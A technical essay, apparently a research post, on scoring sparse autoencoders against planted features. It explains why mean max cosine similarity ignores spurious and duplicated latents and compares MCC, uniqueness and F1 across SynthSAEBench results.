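Imperfect copies raise MMCS because it scores each feature only by its closest latent. Suppose several latents approximate the same feature, and their cosines with it vary independently around a mean of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the variation is roughly normal, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of sixteen is 1.77 above. The feature's average MCS therefore rises from 0.90 with one copy to 0.93 with four and 0.95 with sixteen, even though a typical latent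 is no more accurate.

The gain from duplicated latents depends on how much the copies differ in accuracy. If correlated features pull every copy in the same wrong direction, the best copy is hardly better than the rest. Independent errors don't guarantee a large gain either, because in high-dimensional spaces they tend to be nearly the same size.

To see why, write a copy's direction, before scaling it to length one, as f + e, where f is the true feature and e is an error perpendicular to it. If e has length r, the copy's cosine with the feature is

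1/√(1 + r²),

so a cosine of 0.90 corresponds to r = 0.48. Suppose that the error is isotropic, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to f. If its n − 1 entries are independent and normally distributed, r² is the sum of their squares. Large and small squares tend to balance out in a long sum, and r² varies by a fraction of only about √(2/(n − 1)) of its mean. That is 35% in 17 dimensions but 9% in 256. For copies with a typical cosine c, the standard deviation of the cosines is approximately

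c(1 − c²) / √(2(n − 1)).

The table shows the result for a typical cosine of 0.90.

| Dimension n | Standard deviation of cosines | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.030 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 768 | 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

A standard deviation of 0.03 thus fits isotropic errors in about 17 dimensions. In the 256 dimensions of Conjecture's first experiment, sixteen copies would raise the score by only about 0.01, because they would all be at almost the same angle to the feature, about 26 degrees.

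Averaging the copies would raise the cosine much more. Independent errors partly cancel, so the mean of sixteen copies has an error a quarter as long and a cosine of 0.99 with the feature. If the copies are active together, the dictionary can therefore represent the feature far more accurately than MMCS indicates.

Conjecture's results show no sign that duplicated latents raise MMCS much. The score declined slowly as dictionaries got wider, so any gain from extra matches was smaller than the losses from other causes.

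A search for duplicates can also miss imperfect copies. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.90 with the same feature and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is only about 0.90² = 0.81. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures duplication as the share of latents whose cosine with some other latent exceeds 0.9. Under that rule, two equally accurate copies with independent errors count as duplicates only if each has a cosine of at least about 0.95 with the feature.

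The autoencoders in that paper divide their latents among several "experts", only some of which process a given input. Near-duplicate latents were common when one expert processed each input and much rarer when two or more did. One likely reason is that experts working alone must each learn the most common features.

### Copies in the latent-averaged score

Duplicated latents can raise the latent-averaged score. If all 512 latents in a dictionary are copies of one planted feature, every latent matches that feature perfectly, so the score is 1. Ordinary MMCS for the same dictionary is about 0.002, because 511 of the 512 features have no better match than a single random direction would give.

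In a less extreme dictionary, copying a latent raises the score whenever that latent's best match is above the average. In the worked example, a copy of the first latent, whose best match is 1.00, raises the average from 0.80 to 0.84, while a copy of the third, whose best match is 0.60, lowers it to 0.76. Duplicating every latent the same number of times leaves the score unchanged. The latent-averaged score can therefore rise just because training has produced more copies of features the dictionary had already learned, which are probably the common ones.

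Combining the two averages reduces the gain from duplicated latents but does not remove it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different seeds by computing the mean of the largest absolute cosines in each direction between the two dictionaries, then averaging the two results. If a planted-feature experiment averaged its two scores in the same way, the dictionary with 512 copies of one feature would score about 0.53. The paper also counts shared latents by a stricter rule that requires a one-to-one pairing.

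### One latent as the match for several features

In the converse of duplication, one latent is the best match for several features, and MMCS counts it once for each of them. This is why a merged dictionary, with one latent for each pair of features, can score 0.71.

The advantage of sharing a latent follows from adding up its contributions. A latent that points exactly along one of k perpendicular features contributes 1 for that feature and 0 for the others. A latent along the sum of all k has a cosine of 1/√k with each, so it contributes

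k × 1/√k = √k.

A latent along the sum of four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, for a total of 2, while a latent that matches one feature exactly has a total of 1. In a space with 100 perpendicular features, a dictionary containing only one exact feature has an MMCS of 0.01. A dictionary containing only a latent along the sum of all 100 has an MMCS of 0.10, although that latent can't distinguish any feature from the rest.

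In a larger dictionary, the features that a latent misses still have chance matches elsewhere. If those matches average b, learning one of the k features exactly gives a total of 1 + (k − 1)b. For k of at least 2, the sum gives a higher total when

√k < 1/b − 1.

With b = 0.19, as in Conjecture's first experiment, merging up to about 18 features scores higher than learning one of them and missing the others. With b = 0.35, the limit is three features.

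At the width Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, features have to share latents, because 4,096 latents must provide the best matches for 16,384 features, an average of four each. If every latent pointed along the sum of a different set of four features, each feature's best cosine would be about 0.50, and so would MMCS. A dictionary that contains a quarter of the features exactly scores much lower, at 0.36.

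Training can also favour such mixtures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features in their benchmark, explained variance rose but latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features, as expected if latents were mixing features that occur together. They also report a uniqueness score, based on how many different features the latents match best. This score is mainly a check for copies, and it finds the best feature for each latent, whereas MMCS finds the best latent for each feature.

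### Does training remove the copies?

In the conclusion of *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that dictionaries may contain redundant copies of true features, "which MMCS fails to account for". But they did not expect many copies to survive.

They reasoned that a dictionary with more latents than true features should learn all the features and have latents left over, some of which might duplicate a feature. They thought training would probably "kill" all but the most accurate copy of each feature.

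The L1 penalty doesn't discourage exact copies of a latent. If one latent reconstructs a feature with activity 1, two exact copies can do so with activities of 0.5 each, or 0.3 and 0.7. The reconstruction and the total penalty are the same in every case. Choosing the best activities for one input with a fixed dictionary is a lasso problem in which the coefficients can't be negative. The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients. Tibshirani (2012) proved in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* that a lasso problem with more than one solution has infinitely many, all with the same fit and the same total penalty.

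When two latents are imperfect copies of a feature, keeping both can give a lower loss, even with the penalty. Suppose an input contains one feature with strength 1, λ is 0.2, and two latents have cosines of 0.90 with the feature and 0.81 with each other. The lowest possible loss is 0.36 with one latent and 0.29 with both, because their errors partly cancel. If one latent instead matches the feature exactly, the lowest loss is 0.19, and any activity from an imperfect copy increases it. Training would then silence the imperfect copy on such inputs, as Sharkey and colleagues expected. The penalty can therefore remove an inaccurate copy once another is almost exact, but if both copies are exact, the lowest loss is the same with one or both active.

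Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two language models at once. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. The L1 penalty for a concept present in both models can be the same whether one shared latent or two separate latents represent it. The researchers found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, one latent for each model, with a cosine similarity of 1. They argue that BatchTopK discourages this duplication because it limits how many latents can be active. This limit should discourage copies that are active together, but it does less to discourage copies that respond to different inputs, because each input then activates only one of them.

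Trained autoencoders contain both surviving and dead copies. Michaud and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 7,680 latents and an L1 penalty on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network. A substantial fraction of its latents had a very close neighbour, which they thought might be due to duplication. They also examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, trained with a penalty on the number of active latents. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one they investigated further, which had about 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead on more than 250 million tokens of text. They suggested that one latent in each pair had died during training when the two came too close. This resembles the 2022 prediction, although the penalty was different and the pairs made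 up a tiny fraction of the latents.

One experiment suggests that duplicated latents can also persist when the features are planted. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) planted 80 features and trained TopK autoencoders with 160 latents. After pairing each feature with a different latent, they found an average absolute cosine of 0.95. Absolute MMCS must have been at least as high, because it uses the best latent for each feature, even if two features share one. Yet the agreement between dictionaries from different seeds was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to several latents being similarly good matches for one feature, so that different runs settled on different sets. That is plausible, but the 0.77 is an average over all 160 latents, so surplus latents that resembled no feature could also have lowered it.

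### Best matches and one-to-one pairing across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much it matters in practice when several directions share a best match. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random seeds for the initial weights. They had no planted features to compare against, so they used one autoencoder's learned dictionary in place of the true features.

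Paulo and Belrose compared two ways of matching the latents. The first was the nearest-match search that MMCS uses. They objected that it can map many latents to the same counterpart. The second was the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

For the vast majority of latents, both methods gave the same cosine, because the one-to-one algorithm had paired them with their nearest neighbours. The exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour was already paired with another latent. The one-to-one algorithm paired these with a less similar latent, while the first method allowed several latents to share a nearest neighbour. Since there were relatively few exceptions, the mean of the largest cosines was only slightly higher than the mean after one-to-one pairing. The two means also followed nearly the same trends when Paulo and Belrose varied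 the width, the number of active latents and the length of training.

The choice of method hardly affected their main result either. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of latents were shared under one-to-one pairing, and the share was essentially the same when they matched each latent by largest cosine instead. They still preferred one-to-one pairing as more principled.

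The small gap shows that latents in these two dictionaries rarely shared a match, but either dictionary could still contain copies. If both had learned three copies of the same feature, one-to-one pairing could match each copy to a different one in the other dictionary, and the two methods would agree. The methods differ only when one dictionary has more copies of a feature than the other, or when one latent is the best match for several latents in the other dictionary.

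Planted features are a different case because the true list contains each feature only once and often differs in length from the dictionary. In the earlier example of 512 features and a dictionary with 256 merged latents and 256 random ones, MMCS is 0.71 because both features in each pair match their merged latent. One-to-one pairing matches that latent to only one of them and leaves the other with a roughly random match, so the average is at most about 0.45.

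## Why do spurious latents cost nothing?

A latent affects MMCS only if it is the closest match for at least one true feature. The other latents could be noise, mixtures or anything else, and the score would be the same.

### The proof

Let mᵢ be the MCS of feature i, and add a latent with direction d to the dictionary. The feature's new MCS is

max(mᵢ, cos(fᵢ, d)) ≥ mᵢ.

No feature's MCS falls, so their average, which is MMCS, can't fall either.

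The proof holds for any d, even one that is random or points away from every true feature. It also holds for absolute cosines, and repeating the step extends it to any number of added latents. Removing a latent can therefore never raise the score, so a researcher who finds and deletes every spurious latent will see no improvement in MMCS.

MMCS measures only whether the true features are present in the dictionary. With G true features, at most G latents can be best matches, so in a dictionary of 8G latents, at least seven in eight have no effect on the score.

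In principle, adding enough random latents would produce a high score, but this is practical only in very small spaces. In 256 dimensions, a random dictionary would need more than 10⁹⁰ latents to reach 0.9. A more realistic problem is a dictionary that has learned the true features along with many directions that match no true feature.

### Seven spurious latents for every true one

Suppose a dictionary of 4,096 latents in Conjecture's 2022 setting contains all 512 features exactly, and its other 3,584 latents are random directions. Its MMCS is 1.0 with or without a correction for chance, although 87.5% of its latents are spurious.

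The latent-averaged score is much lower. Each exact latent contributes 1, and each random latent contributes about 0.19, its chance match among 512 features:

(512 × 1 + 3,584 × 0.19) / 4,096 ≈ 0.29.

The difference matters to anyone interpreting the dictionary without a list of true features. If they examined ten latents at random, there would be a 26% chance that none was a true feature.

Spurious latents are only free as additions, however. When the width is fixed, each one can displace a true feature, as a duplicate does.

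### A deliberate choice

Sharkey and colleagues said that MMCS can score dictionaries of any width because it ignores unmatched latents. A score that penalised every surplus latent would mark down a wide dictionary even if it contained all the features.

Researchers in dictionary learning had already made the same choice. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, studied dictionaries with more atoms than the one that generated the data. They took the squared distance from each true atom to the nearest learned atom or its opposite, and averaged over the true atoms. For vectors of length one, this equals

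2 × (1 − absolute MMCS),

so the two scores always rank dictionaries in the same order. Sulam and colleagues noted that a small distance means close recovery of the true atoms, whatever the "extra" ones are.

In 2022, Sharkey and colleagues concluded from the high scores of wide dictionaries that the autoencoder "appears robust to overparameterization". MMCS supports this only in the sense that the true features were still there. At eight times the width, at least 3,584 of the 4,096 latents had no influence on the score.

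The researchers called the surplus latents "redundant", but MMCS can't show whether they were copies, mixtures or dead. Their separate count of dead latents gives only part of the answer, because it doesn't show whether the surplus latents that stayed active were copies or mixtures.

### Why the measured score fell anyway

The slight fall in MMCS at large widths in the 2022 results doesn't contradict the proof, because each dictionary was trained separately rather than by adding latents to a smaller one. The most likely cause is the weaker penalty on each latent, which lets more latents be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong* that too many active latents can make learned directions mix several features.

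Training at a greater width can also improve recovery. Sulam and colleagues planted 70 atoms in 50 dimensions and generated 300 signals, each combining three atoms. They then trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms. Recovery improved as the dictionary grew beyond 70 atoms, until it was too large to train well on 300 signals. Part of the improvement could have come from more candidates for each match. But even after they cut the wide dictionary back to 70 atoms, recovery was still better than with ordinary training.

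A wider dictionary starts with more random atoms, so some are likely to begin close to a true atom. To test whether this was the whole explanation, Sulam and colleagues repeated the training with only the starting atoms that had ended up in the reduced dictionary, and the results got worse. The surplus atoms therefore seem to have helped during training as well as at the start.

Noise can reverse the benefit of a wider dictionary. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hiding Data Helps* that a very wide dictionary can reconstruct noisy data better than the true dictionary while failing to contain the true atoms. Suppose each signal combines k atoms, and the learner may use only k. A wide enough dictionary can have an atom close to every useful combination of two true atoms. The learner can then use k atoms to approximate a combination of 2k true ones, and use the extra capacity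 to fit the noise. This can happen however strong the signal is.

The theorem probably doesn't explain the decline in 2022. The 2022 data had no added noise, and for signals of limited size the construction needs a width on the order of p²d, where p is the number of true atoms and d is the dimension. With 512 features in 256 dimensions, that is about 67 million latents, ignoring the constant factor. But the theorem does show that retraining the whole dictionary at a larger width can lose true features, which would lower MMCS.

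### Dead and live surplus latents

If the 3,584 random latents in the example never activate, the autoencoder gives the same reconstructions as one with only the 512 exact latents. Dead surplus latents do take up memory and computation, and a researcher can find them by checking which latents never activate.

Live surplus latents can take over activity that belongs to true features. Suppose an experimenter plants perpendicular features for "dog" and "golden retriever", and "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". The dictionary contains both directions exactly, plus a surplus latent along their sum. When both features are present at strength 1 and the penalty weight is 0.2, the lowest loss is 0.38 using the two exact latents but 0.27 using the surplus latent alone, because the surplus latent needs less total activity than the two exact ones.

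If the encoder learns this solution, the "dog" latent responds only to dogs that aren't golden retrievers. The "golden retriever" latent never activates, because its feature never occurs alone. Both features still have an MCS of 1. Excluding dead latents would lower the "golden retriever" feature's MCS to 0.71, the feature's cosine with the sum, but MCS still wouldn't show that the "dog" latent fails to respond to golden retrievers.

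Researchers call such gaps in language models feature absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes general latents that stop responding wherever more specific latents can respond instead. It also describes a related problem in which a latent for punctuation splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. As dictionaries get wider, many of the added latents are narrower versions of existing ones.

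Surplus latents don't always interfere in this way. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on planted features that each occurred independently in 20% of inputs. The widest dictionaries had 100 latents for 10 features in 50 dimensions, and 10,000 latents for 500 features in 1,000 dimensions. They recorded which latents responded to each feature alone, then checked whether the same latents responded when two features occurred together.

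The "dog" dictionary would fail this test completely, because the pair activates a latent that neither feature activates alone. In the smaller experiment, Bolik and colleagues found good agreement, mostly between 0.8 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the larger one, agreement was poor for very narrow dictionaries but high for sufficiently wide ones. So when features were independent, surplus latents seldom came to represent pairs of them.

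That is encouraging, but training on independent features is unlikely to produce latents for particular pairs anyway. In the larger experiment, the test inputs also contained only one or two features, while an average training input contained at least 100. And a spurious latent that always responds to the same single feature would pass.

Live surplus latents are probably more common now than in 2022. Shi and colleagues describe a newer method that trains dead latents on whatever the reconstruction has missed. Without preventive measures, up to 90% of latents die in very wide dictionaries. With this method and a better starting point for the encoder, only 7% died in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4.

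In a language model, some of the revived latents may learn real features. But in planted data where the dictionary already contains every feature, revived latents would probably become copies or mixtures of those features. MMCS would be 1 whether or not they were revived.

### Pruning the surplus

Ignoring spurious latents is reasonable. When the features are unknown, researchers should first make sure they miss none, because they can discard a spurious latent later but can't study a feature that the dictionary doesn't contain.

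Sulam and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. They trained 100 atoms on 500 signals built from 70 true atoms, and each learned atom was either very close to a true atom or resembled none. The signals used the close ones most often. Keeping only the 70 most used atoms removed most of the surplus without consulting the true dictionary, and the result was better than training 70 atoms from the start.

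They also proved a guarantee for this rule. If each signal combines few enough atoms and the surplus atoms overlap little with the true ones, the single atom that best fits a signal is always a true one. The experiments also hinted at the true number of atoms, because use of the least-used atom dropped sharply as soon as the dictionary had more than 70.

The objection is that, without the ground truth, nobody knows which latents to prune. Sulam and colleagues' rule worked under favourable conditions. They kept exactly the right number of atoms, all true atoms were equally common, and most of the experiments had no noise. The benefit shrank steadily as they added noise.

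When some features occur much less often than others, a latent for a rare true feature can look surplus. In the more realistic data of Korznikov and colleagues, the most common features occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Keeping only the most used latents would discard latents for rare features first and keep a spurious latent that responds to a common combination of features. For example, the surplus "golden retriever" latent is active exactly as often as the feature.

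Researchers have other ways to choose latents, but each has a similar weakness:

- **Agreement between training runs.** Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents in a dictionary of about 131,000 reappeared when they changed the random seed. Discarding the other 70% would also discard any real feature that only one run had found.
- **Interpretability.** *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with ones trained on models whose weights are still random. Their quality scores were broadly similar. Some latents from a random model may still track real properties of the text, such as individual words, but a good score doesn't show that the model has learned the corresponding feature.
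- **Relevance to a task.** *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a statistical method that pairs each latent with an artificial counterpart, or knockoff, which has no link of its own to the outcome. Keeping only latents that clearly outperform their knockoffs limits the expected share of false discoveries. But a mixture of two features can help to predict an outcome too, so relevance doesn't establish that a latent corresponds to a single feature.

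Removing live latents from a sparse autoencoder can also make it necessary to retrain the encoder. In the "dog" example, the encoder has learned to keep both exact latents inactive when a golden retriever is present, so if a researcher deletes the surplus latent, nothing responds to those inputs until the encoder is retrained. Sulam and colleagues didn't have this problem because their method has no fixed encoder. It searches for the best combination of atoms for every signal, so the remaining atoms can take over immediately.

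An experimenter can test a pruning rule on planted data before using it on a language model. The experimenter applies the rule without consulting the true features, then compares MMCS before and after pruning. In the 4,096-latent example, a rule that keeps all 512 exact latents leaves the score at 1.0, while one that deletes half of them lowers it to about 0.6. A rule that deletes nothing also leaves the score at 1.0, so the experimenter has to count the remaining spurious latents too.

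### A test for false positives

Soon after the 2022 report came out, a reader proposed testing the method on data that clearly have few features, to see whether it would find features that weren't there. The reader suggested a mixture of a dozen Gaussians, which are round clusters of points, or random points in a square, which have no sparse features. The reader also worried that an autoencoder could use many sparse latents to fit noise. One of the researchers replied that noise might be a problem and that they would be curious to see the results.

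*SAEs you can see*, a later post about using autoencoders to sort points into clusters, comes close to the first suggestion. It uses four artificial two-dimensional datasets with 5, 5, 10 and 18 clusters. The autoencoder receives each point as 100 numbers that measure its closeness to 100 reference points. Only one latent can be active at a time, so each latent defines a cluster.

Most of the experiments used as many latents as there were true clusters, so there was no surplus to study. One test in the post varied the number of latents, based on the idea that the reconstruction error should stop falling once there are enough. The error levelled off at the correct number for one of the datasets with five clusters, but showed no clear change at the correct number for the other three. The test didn't measure what the surplus latents had learned. They were unlikely to be dead, because the training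 method pushed inactive latents back into use, so some had probably split real clusters.

Anders and colleagues unintentionally came close to the second suggestion. In the version of their colour-and-shape experiment where the two strengths varied independently, the activations filled a square evenly, and the autoencoders learned diagonals that pointed to its corners.

The penalty on total activity favors latents that point toward the corners of the square. If the square runs from −1 to 1 on each axis, reconstructing a point exactly takes an average total activity of 1 with latents along the axes, but only 0.94 with latents along the diagonals. An evenly filled square can therefore produce four clear, repeatable directions just because of its shape. However, these autoencoders weren't too wide for their data.

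Bolik and colleagues used dictionaries with up to 20 times as many latents as features, which is wide enough for the proposed test, but their measure compared sets of active latents. None of these experiments combined few features, a wide dictionary, and a count of the live latents that matched no feature.

An experimenter could test for spurious latents with little compute by planting 12 features in 256 dimensions, training 4,096 latents, and counting the live ones whose best cosine with any feature is near the chance value of 0.10. MMCS could not replace this count, because at most 12 of the latents, or 0.3% of the dictionary, could affect the score.

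## Which other numbers make a reported score readable?

A dictionary with an MMCS of 1.0 can still have many surplus latents, and its latents may not be active on the right inputs. The latent-averaged score helps detect surplus latents. Researchers also use four other scores, three of which can be computed from the two lists of directions alone.

### The companion scores

The one-to-one matching score, or mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs features with latents so that no feature or latent appears twice and the total absolute cosine is as large as possible. For G features and J latents, the score is

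MCC = (total absolute cosine of the pairs) / min(G, J).

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing, but its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary's size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to pair two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

The uniqueness fraction is the number of different features that are the most similar feature to at least one latent, divided by J. Two copies of the same latent have the same most similar feature, so copies lower the fraction.

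The share of features matched above a cut-off, which Chen and colleagues call the feature recovery rate, is the modern form of the K-SVD test. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, use a cut-off of 0.8.

The fourth score, F1, measures activity. It combines a latent's precision P and recall R as a detector for its most similar feature:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction but is active on only half of the inputs that contain its feature, and on no others. The feature's MCS is 1, but the latent's F1 is 0.67, because its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. F1 also has a floor that depends on the feature's frequency p. A latent that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.57 for a feature present in 40% of inputs and 0.001 for one present in 0.05%.

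### Three dictionaries

Three dictionaries for Conjecture's 2022 setting, which has 512 features in 256 dimensions, show how the direction-based scores differ. Dictionary A contains each feature exactly once. Dictionary B adds 3,584 random latents to A. Dictionary C contains half of the features, each learned twice.

| | A: exact | B: exact plus random | C: half, each twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 512 | 4,096 | 512 |
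| MMCS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Latent-averaged MMCS | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Share of features above 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Uniqueness | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

MCC and MMCS give about the same scores on all three dictionaries, although MCC uses each latent only once and so might be expected to correct for both surplus latents and copies. For B, MCC pairs the 512 features with their exact latents, drops the 3,584 random latents and divides by 512, the size of the smaller set. For C, it has to pair each copy with a different feature, but the only features left are the 256 missing from the dictionary. Those pairs have cosines of about 0.18, close to the chance matches that MMCS already gives the missing features.

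The latent-averaged score reveals the random latents in B, and uniqueness reveals the copies in C. Deleting the 256 copies from C would raise its uniqueness to 1 and leave both averages unchanged. It would also raise MCC from 0.59 to 1.0, even though the dictionary would still contain only half of the features. The remaining 256 latents would be fewer than the features, so MCC would leave out the missing ones.

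Uniqueness is harder to interpret for B. At most G features can be matched, so uniqueness can't exceed G/J when the dictionary has more latents than there are true features. B's 0.125 is therefore the highest possible value for its width. A dictionary with eight exact copies of every feature would have the same uniqueness, and so would 4,096 random directions, because with eight latents per feature nearly every feature is the closest one to some latent.

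Uniqueness detects copies but doesn't measure recovery, so random directions can also have high uniqueness when there is no such limit. If 512 random latents each match one of 512 features, about 1 − 1/e = 63% of the features are matched at least once. A dictionary that learned nothing would thus have higher uniqueness than C, which learned half of the features exactly.

### Dividing by the smaller set

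MCC averages over latents or features, whichever are fewer. If there are at least as many latents as features, it averages over features, so surplus latents can't lower it, just as they can't lower MMCS. If there are fewer latents than features, it averages over latents, so features left unmatched can't lower it.

Song and colleagues report an MCC of 0.95 for 160 latents and 80 planted features, averaged over features, and an MCC of 0.75 for 80 latents and 800 features, averaged over latents. The first average leaves out 80 latents and the second leaves out 720 features, so they describe different things. Song and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly.

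It is clearer to report the usual MCC with the number of latents and features it leaves unpaired than to divide by the size of the larger set. Dividing by the larger set would lower the score for unpaired vectors, so B would score 0.125, and a perfect dictionary of 4,096 latents for 16,384 features would score 0.25. A low score could then come from inaccurate directions, a mismatch in size, or both.

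MCC needs a chance baseline too. In another experiment, Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions and trained 16 latents. The TopK design reached an MCC of 0.97 and the standard design 0.63. With so few dimensions, 16 random directions have an absolute MMCS of 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers that only to a roughly estimated 0.6. TopK therefore clearly beat chance, but the standard design may have done little better than chance.

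The name MCC can also refer to a different quantity. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) studies a version from representation learning that correlates the activities of latents and true factors across a sample of inputs, instead of comparing directions. The encoders were built by hand rather than trained, so any wrong score came from the measure. When the true factors were strongly correlated, MCC rose as high as 0.97 even though the encoder mixed them. MCC was also too high for encoders that mixed the factors and had more outputs than factors.

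Random outputs unrelated to the factors also scored above zero, roughly in proportion to √(2 ln m / n) for m outputs and n sampled inputs. The same rough rule gives the chance baseline of MMCS, with the dimension in place of n. More data therefore lowers the chance level of the activity-based MCC but not that of the direction-based MCC.

The other measures failed in different cases. One common score, which measures whether each output helps predict only one factor, was perfect even when the encoder had lost nine of ten factors. The latent-averaged score would also be perfect in that case. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is trustworthy in every setting.

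### Results on SynthSAEBench

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose MCC, uniqueness and F1 as the main measures of recovery, alongside explained variance for reconstruction. The frequencies of the 16,384 features range from 40% of inputs to 0.05%. An average input contains 34 of them, about 25 of which are among the 4,096 most common. The researchers trained five designs at the recommended width of 4,096 latents, using five random seeds for each setting. These are the averages for 25 active latents per input:

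| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Matryoshka recovered the features best but came fourth in reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, reconstructed the data best but had the worst F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. For the other designs, explained variance fell as well.

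The differences are much larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.003 for MCC and 0.005 for F1.

MCC and F1 don't always agree. Matching pursuit has a higher MCC than the L1 design but a lower F1, so its directions are better but its latents are worse detectors. BatchTopK's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.82 when the number of active latents was reduced from 25 to 20, while its MCC stayed at about 0.75. Allowing more latents to be active raises recall but lowers precision, and MCC doesn't depend on either.

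MCC and F1 can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more between inputs, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. They suggest that strong occurrences make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. The L1 design had the worst MCC in the standard benchmark but the best when strengths varied most.

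If 4,096 latents were each matched to one of 16,384 features at random, uniqueness would be about 0.88. The L1 design's 0.90 is barely above that level, and matching pursuit's 0.83 is below it, which suggests that many of its latents match the same features. All five designs are far above chance on MCC, where the random level is only about 0.15.

The F1 of a supervised classifier is a useful upper reference point for an autoencoder's F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained simple classifiers, called logistic-regression probes, to detect the 4,096 most common features directly from the data, using labels showing which features were present. The autoencoders were trained without these labels. The probes' average F1 was 0.974, compared with 0.88 for the best autoencoder, so the data contain enough information to detect these features much more reliably than the autoencoders did.

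### Why width matters for the choice of score

An average over all the true features would be a poor target for such a narrow dictionary. MMCS is only about 0.36 for 4,096 exact latents but 0.50 for four-feature mixtures, so tuning a design to raise MMCS could reward mixtures. MCC is 1 for the exact dictionary and about 0.50 for the mixtures.

MCC does not measure which features the dictionary has learned, so a dictionary of the 4,096 rarest features would still score 1.0. In practice, training favours common features, which an experimenter can check by reporting recovery separately for common and rare ones.

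A perfect MCC may also be out of reach for a narrow dictionary trained on reconstruction. The direction that minimises the squared error for a latent includes a share of any missing features that tend to occur with its own. Suppose a parent feature always occurs with exactly one of four perpendicular child features, each equally often and as strong as the parent. If the dictionary has a latent for the parent but none for the children, the best decoder vector is

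f + (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)/4,

where f is the parent's direction and f₁ to f₄ are the children's. Its cosine with f is 1/√1.25 = 0.89, even if the latent is active on exactly the right inputs.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post by one of the benchmark's creators, estimates this limit. The creator supplied a decoder of 4,096 vectors with the correct feature activities and trained only the vectors. MCC reached about 0.87, so an autoencoder that scores 0.84 is closer to the practical limit than to a perfect score of 1.

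In the post's experiment, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, spent about two days designing and testing changes to the Matryoshka autoencoder, with occasional suggestions from the creator. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, while MCC rose only from 0.78 to 0.84. If every latent were equally far from its feature, an MCC of 0.84 would mean an angle of 33 degrees. One reader found it odd that latents could be active at the right times and still point so far from their features. Missing features are a likely explanation, because they tilt the decoder vectors without necessarily making the latents worse detectors.

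The creator suspected that some of the gains came from overfitting to this benchmark, and early tests on language models gave mixed results. The experiment still shows that a nearly perfect F1 can occur alongside a mediocre MCC, so neither score can replace the other.

### Planted features as a check on other benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used planted features to check three indirect tests from SAEBench, a widely used suite for evaluating autoencoders for language models. Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can detect a concept using only a few latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important to one class and checks whether classifiers for related classes still work. Spurious correlation removal tries to correct a biased classifier by removing the latents linked to a misleading attribute.

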